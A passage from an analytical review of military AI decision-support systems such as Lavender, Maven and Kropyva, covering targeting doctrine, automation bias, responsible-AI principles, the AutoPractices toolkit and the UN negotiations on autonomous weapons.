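The review's most important finding is that the targeting doctrine and the rules of engagement, the orders governing when and against whom soldiers may use force, contributed as much to the harm in Gaza as the software did. According to Abraham's sources, before 7 October the military put only senior commanders on its list of individuals to kill, and analysts checked each one's home and whereabouts by hand. Afterwards it made every suspected operative a target and accepted many more civilian deaths per strike. Nadibaidze and colleagues also point to the older Dahiya doctrine, which reportedly called for deliberately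 disproportionate force against places from which rockets were fired.

Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. Under the old rules, most of the 1,000 would be too junior to attack, and analysts would examine the rest closely. Under the new rules, the military could bomb all 1,000 at home with their families, so more people would die even though the error rate is the same.

Nadibaidze and colleagues go further and write that the destruction did not result from the tools' outputs or technical characteristics. This understates the software's role. People chose the policy of attacking every junior member, but it needs tens of thousands of names, and software made it practicable. An Israeli colonel said that AI had for the first time allowed the military to assemble targets faster than it attacked them.

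To show the scale of the harm, the review gives two figures as civilian death tolls, but both include fighters. The first, 41,020, comes from the UN's humanitarian office and repeats the Gaza health ministry's count of everyone killed, which does not separate civilians from fighters. The second, 186,000, is a rough projection for the whole war from a letter to *The Lancet* whose writers assumed four indirect deaths, from causes such as disease and lack of medical care, for every death already reported. Neither figure shows how many people died in strikes planned with the help of AI.

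### Benefits, and whether AI may nominate targets

The review acknowledges that these systems have military and humanitarian uses. They can quickly analyse data that would take people months to go through, which can help an army understand the battlefield sooner and act first. Ukrainian officials say such analysis helped them retake cities. The International Committee of the Red Cross accepts that faster and broader analysis may help commanders comply with the law. Software can also help warn civilians of danger, estimate the damage from hitting a power plant, or plan mine clearance, for which Ukraine uses another Palantir product.

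Brad Boyd and John Tramazzo disagreed in the newsletter *Killer Robot Cocktail Party* about letting AI nominate targets, which means formally proposing them for attack. Boyd sees no great problem with AI identifying objects when people correct its mistakes, but he considers it unsafe for AI to nominate targets, especially when there is little time to catch errors. Tramazzo replies that it does not matter who or what proposes a target, because staffs and commanders "will (and must)" always vet it.

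Tramazzo is right about the duty. Human analysts also nominate the wrong targets, and the law requires the same care whoever made the suggestion. But Tramazzo's "will" is also a prediction, and the reports from Gaza are evidence against it. Boyd's distinction is hard to draw in practice. If Maven puts a yellow box around a vehicle and the officer has 45 seconds, the box works much like a nomination. Wood and colleagues lean towards Boyd because nomination lets people hand a machine the choice of who might die, but they concede that a system that only processes intelligence can make the same mistakes.

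### What carries over from one system to another

Wood and colleagues mainly argue that people should stop criticising "AI" in general, because an objection to one kind of system may not apply to another. For example, a face-recognition program may be biased by how people look. A program that transcribes intercepted Russian radio cannot have that bias, but it may misread a harmless local expression as suspicious.

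This is a fair warning to anyone who treats the review's three cases as alike. Lavender estimates a person's allegiance from habits and contacts, while Kropyva helps to aim a gun. Kropyva does not raise the worry that journalists may look like couriers, although a hurried operator could trust either system too much. The review's types partly address the warning. Wood and colleagues deliberately leave aside how the context of use affects each system, which is where the review is strongest. In their survey, Lavender would count as the same system under the old and new Israeli rules.

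*AI for Military Decision-Making*, CSET's assessment by Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025), offers a better way to sort the cases. Its criteria are whether a system has a clear purpose, whether its data support its conclusions, and how well people and software work together. It also separates predictions that follow from physical laws from predictions about human behaviour, for which accurate models do not exist. By that distinction, Kropyva's calculations deserve much more trust than Lavender's scores. CSET also warns that large language models can produce confident-sounding errors and made-up reasons for them, a danger that has grown since the 2024 review, which barely mentions such models.

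Both groups recommend better training and continual testing. CSET advises commanders to decide when and where staff may use a system, require operators in lethal operations to pass an examination, recertify units regularly, appoint a responsible AI officer, and record errors and harm. Nadibaidze and colleagues want protocols that give staff a real opportunity to question an output and consider its legal and humanitarian consequences, and regular audits of how well they do this. They also want states to agree on rules for human–machine interaction, in talks that include scholars and civil society.

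The review goes further than CSET on speed. It expresses doubt that general limits on the pace of targeting are realistic but calls for limits in populated areas. None of CSET's five measures includes such limits, but CSET's error records would help determine whether they are necessary.

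## Responsible AI principles and advice to states

In 2023 the United States issued a political declaration on using military AI responsibly. Fifty other states had endorsed it by January 2024. More than 55 states supported a similar Call to Action at the first REAIM summit in February 2023. The principles in such texts commonly include respect for international law, accountability, human oversight and proper training.

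In their April 2024 essay, which they describe as the basis of HuMach, Bode and Nadibaidze explain why these principles are worth studying. Talks on autonomous weapons focus mostly on what happens when nobody intervenes. Responsible AI starts from the same assumption as HuMach, that people will work with AI in many military tasks, so it also covers situations such as an analyst reading a ranked list of suspects.

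### What the principles settle and what they leave open

Bode and Nadibaidze see this breadth as progress because it lets governments discuss problems that arise while a person is still formally in charge. Researchers who study people working with automated systems have found many such problems. Operators misunderstand what the system is doing, lose track of the situation, and perform badly when they suddenly have to step in.

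The principles give little guidance on any of this. Bode and Nadibaidze call responsible AI a "floating signifier", a term that people can interpret to suit their own interests. At the summit in The Hague, most participants agreed that states should be responsible but did not agree on how. A government could say, without contradicting the principles, that the officer with forty minutes and the officer with forty seconds both provide human oversight.

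The essay also connects this ambiguity to a dispute between the United States, which prefers soft law (non-binding commitments), and many other states, which want a treaty. Vague principles help governments that want to stop at guidelines, because they can point to a commitment without saying how they will carry it out.

Vagueness alone is not a strong objection to responsible AI principles, because the law of armed conflict also relies on open terms such as "excessive" and "feasible", which military manuals and court judgments have made more precise over time. But no court can rule that a state broke its promise to use AI responsibly, as it could rule that an attack was excessive. This supports the essay's conclusion that guidelines are not enough.

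Nadibaidze has continued this work for HuMach. In the abstract of her March 2025 seminar for AI Lund, she argues that working with AI helps shape the abilities that human control requires. For example, an analyst who has used target-recognition software for two years may no longer search an image as they once did. A rule that only requires the analyst's judgement therefore relies on an ability that the software may have changed. The abstract gives her research aims but no findings on the responsible AI framework.

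### Asking experts about good practice

AutoPractices, the European-funded sister project, tried to supply some of the missing detail by asking people who know the field. The team invited lawyers, current and former military personnel, engineers, academics and members of civil society from every continent except Antarctica, and 49 people took part. Those who agreed to be named include HuMach's partner Denise Garcia and Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who led Project Maven in its early years. Nathan Wood, who rejects Bode's idea of machine agency, also took part.

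Between October 2024 and March 2025, the AutoPractices team collected answers to an online questionnaire and interviewed some participants for its map of practices, *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (2025). The questionnaire had eight open questions. One asked for three activities that help people exercise agency, and another for three that harm it.

Before collecting any answers, the researchers listed nine themes that they expected from earlier literature. They then read the responses several times, labelled passages by theme and merged the labels into eight broader themes:

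- AI should not replace human decisions, especially on the use of force.
- People must be able to intervene.
- Users and developers should exchange feedback.
- Everyone involved needs training.
- Political and policy choices must continue throughout a system's life.
- Testing should be extensive and ongoing.
- People must remain accountable.
- Armed forces need detailed ways to assess risk.

Participants discussed a draft at two workshops in May and June 2025. The themes on replacing people, training, testing and accountability closely match what the team expected. This may be because the literature was right or because the researchers' expectations influenced their findings.

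The questionnaire defined human agency as the capacity to understand a system and foresee its effects, to deliberate and decide in time, and to act in a way that affects how the system is used. This definition is more practical than Bode's spectrum because someone can check each part separately. The officer with forty seconds may understand the software but has no time to deliberate. However, the definition also showed participants what the project wanted to strengthen before they had said anything.

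AutoPractices published no breakdown of participants by profession, out of concern that its categories might not match how people saw themselves, so readers cannot tell how many participants had used military AI in operations. Most answers concerned the early stages of a system's lifecycle, which AutoPractices takes as a sign of how important those stages are. It could equally mean that most participants knew more about design and law than about combat operations.

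### What the toolkit recommends

The January 2026 toolkit contains 54 sets of practices, arranged by stage of the lifecycle.

| Stage | Sets of practices | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before development | 11 | Identify tasks for which AI is unsuitable |
| Research and development | 7 | Show users several options and the data behind a target |
| Procurement | 3 | Avoid depending on one supplier |
| Testing | 8 | Use independent auditors and do not rely on sellers' claims |
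| Education and training | 7 | Practise checking outputs against other sources |
| Political and strategic decisions | 3 | Consider whether using AI could escalate a conflict |
| Command and tactical use | 6 | Slow the pace, or have several operators review a target |
| Review, reuse or retirement | 4 | Retest the system after an update |
| All stages | 5 | Add safeguards for systems that keep learning in use |

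The team draws four general recommendations from these practices. Armed forces should set limits on a system before anyone builds it, keep users and developers in contact, and train people at every stage. Each organisation should also write its own plan for applying the practices.

If the advice had been followed in the second headquarters, designers would have put the alternative buildings and the evidence on the screen, and the officer could have asked a colleague to review the case. Officials might have decided years earlier that nobody should use the software on buildings at that speed.

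But the toolkit gives no minimum time for a decision and no risk threshold above which a second person must check it. It calls for "appropriate" human intervention, datasets and documentation, although Bode and Nadibaidze had criticised responsible AI for leaving "appropriate" interaction undefined. The team left these points open deliberately, reasoning that no single solution fits every military. This is sensible for a guide meant for both air defence crews and intelligence staff, but a government could permit forty-second approvals and still say that it follows the toolkit.

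A consultation like this can show what informed people consider good practice. Participants reviewed both the map and the draft toolkit, so the researchers are unlikely to have badly misreported participants' views. Nobody compared units that follow the practices with units that don't, so the consultation can't establish whether the practices work in combat.

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The AutoPractices Project claims only that training reduces such problems, which may well be true. But if the reduction is small, an army could train everyone and still have officers who accept nearly everything on the screen.

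### Advice to the UN and the REAIM commission

Bode and her colleagues were advising states before the toolkit was finished. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, which invited views on military AI other than autonomous weapons. In AutoNorms' *Submission pursuant to A/RES/79/239*, the team replied that UN talks had concentrated on the end of the targeting process and neglected decision support systems. If an officer only ticks a box, they argued, the software in effect plays an autonomous role. They made three proposals:

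- States, companies and researchers should consider how their own ways of designing and using these systems shape what counts as acceptable oversight. The General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, should make decision support central to its debate on military AI.
- They should map problematic practices as well as good ones, across the whole lifecycle.
- States should develop guidance and regulation together with academics, civil society and international organisations, alongside a separate process that builds operational standards from the bottom up.

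The proposal to map problematic practices is the most useful but also the least likely to succeed. A defence ministry may willingly share a training manual, but it has little reason to disclose that its analysts stopped checking a list of targets. AutoPractices asked its participants about harmful activities, but the toolkit presents the results almost entirely as recommendations.

In *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, Bode (2025) argues that states have already given human control a meaning through the weapons they buy and use. The French Crotale air defence system automates decisions in detecting and tracking targets and gives the operator a limited time to override them. The manufacturer of the Kargu-2, a loitering munition, advertised an autonomous mode. After UN experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the drone autonomously, the company said that an operator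 fully performs the drone's missions. Bode argues that such practices produced the norm of reduced control that AutoNorms identified, although states never deliberately chose it.

The evidence that human control has been reduced is stronger than the evidence that states find this appropriate. A navy may dislike giving its crew only seconds to decide but see no other way to stop a missile. Bode also treats the three cases in the 2024 review as representative, although the researchers chose them partly because so much had been published about them.

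Her main advice still holds up. Governments should specify what each person in the process is there to achieve, such as correcting errors, stopping the system in an emergency, slowing decisions down or ensuring that someone is accountable. An officer who must stop a malfunctioning weapon needs an alarm and an off switch, while one who must catch wrong targets needs time and evidence. If a policy requires only "oversight", a ministry could install the off switch and claim that it had also dealt with wrong targets.

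Bode again advises armed forces to map their practices. She adds that they should decide how far AI may restrict people's choices at different levels of risk, and use what researchers have learned about how people and computers interact in other dangerous work.

Bode wrote the brief as an expert for the Global Commission on REAIM, which the Dutch government launched at the 2023 summit. The experts chose their own topics, and their notes, including hers, do not represent the commission's views. The toolkit cites recommendations from the commission's September 2025 report, *Responsible by Design*.

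The toolkit was ready to present by June 2026. At informal UN exchanges on military AI in Geneva, Bode (2026) recommended feedback between users and the people who design and test systems, records that pass on known risks, and "contestation mechanisms" that would let staff check an output against other intelligence and challenge it. Contestation is closest to HuMach's own subject, since an officer who can challenge an output has deliberative space. Bode acknowledged that contestation depends on an organisation that welcomes objections.

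### Nominal control in the UN draft

In the same speech, Bode discussed the GGE on LAWS, the UN group of governmental experts that had been drafting possible rules on autonomous weapons. Citing paragraph 20 of the group's 2026 draft, she said that measures in the text appeared designed to stop human control from becoming nominal, though this was "not explicitly mentioned".

The 18 December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has no paragraph 20 because its numbering restarts in each of five parts, so Bode was probably citing the 5 June 2026 version, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists among the group's documents. The December version does contain a passage very close to her description, under which states should provide understandable interfaces, guidance and training to promote human responsibility and accountability. Other provisions call for measures against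 automation bias and for limits on a weapon's targets, duration, area and number of attacks.

Bode's reading is plausible, since there would be little reason to require a screen that the person can understand if the person's mere presence were enough. According to Article 36 (2024), the July 2024 draft also covered weapons that require "only nominal human input after activation". The December 2025 text omits that phrase, so the drafters had considered the problem and later dealt with it less directly.

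A bigger difficulty is that the draft applies only to autonomous weapons. It would not cover decision-support systems such as Maven and Lavender, or a strike that an officer approves after forty seconds. Decision support was the main example of nominal control that Bode gave in Geneva.

The December text credits no researchers, and its overlap with the group's ideas does not show that the group influenced it, since others have also studied the subject. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research, for instance, published a study of human–machine interfaces in autonomous weapons in 2022. Bode and her colleagues have spoken, written and submitted evidence in relevant forums, but nothing in these documents shows that a government changed a text because of them.

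### Binding rules and standards built from practice

By the summer of 2026, more than 70 states had backed the GGE's draft as a basis for negotiations, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross agreed in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), but objected that the July version did not ban autonomous weapons that target people. It also regretted that the draft no longer limited autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks.

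At the group's last session, in early September, delegates were still discussing how to describe the human role. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the original "human judgment and control" but could accept "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted "human" to apply clearly to both terms, which is a reasonable concern because software can also control a weapon.

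The November review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the group meets, then considered a proposal from seven countries to open negotiations on rules for these weapons. The conference works by consensus, and it agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without promising that it would be binding, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. The UN's wider talks on military AI had reached informal exchanges by June, and the REAIM texts of 2023 and 2024 are voluntary.

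Russia and the United States argue that existing law is sufficient, according to a March 2026 Reuters report in ThePrint. Supporters of a treaty respond that existing law leaves gaps in accountability, and the ICRC wants limits in place before the weapons spread. A treaty could also make restraint easier, because a government may accept slower procedures if it believes its rivals must do the same.

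Armed forces can also adopt standards built from practice without waiting for Russia or the United States to agree, apply them to decision support, and revise them when the software changes. These standards can cover details that diplomats are unlikely to settle, such as what appears on a screen. Their obvious weakness is that the armed forces that most need them can ignore them.

Bode's group supports combining top-down rules with a bottom-up approach. The AutoPractices Project describes its work as complementary to top-down rules because the people who build and use a system determine what a principle means from day to day. AutoNorms adds that this combination could balance national security against humanitarian concerns.

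The group's findings suggest that standards will be hard to make effective without law. AutoPractices asks armed forces to voluntarily reverse a decline in human control that their own wish for speed helped to cause. Binding rules would give them a stronger reason to do so, and detailed standards would help a court or inspector judge whether they had. But even a successful treaty on autonomous weapons in 2028 might not bind their use of decision support systems.
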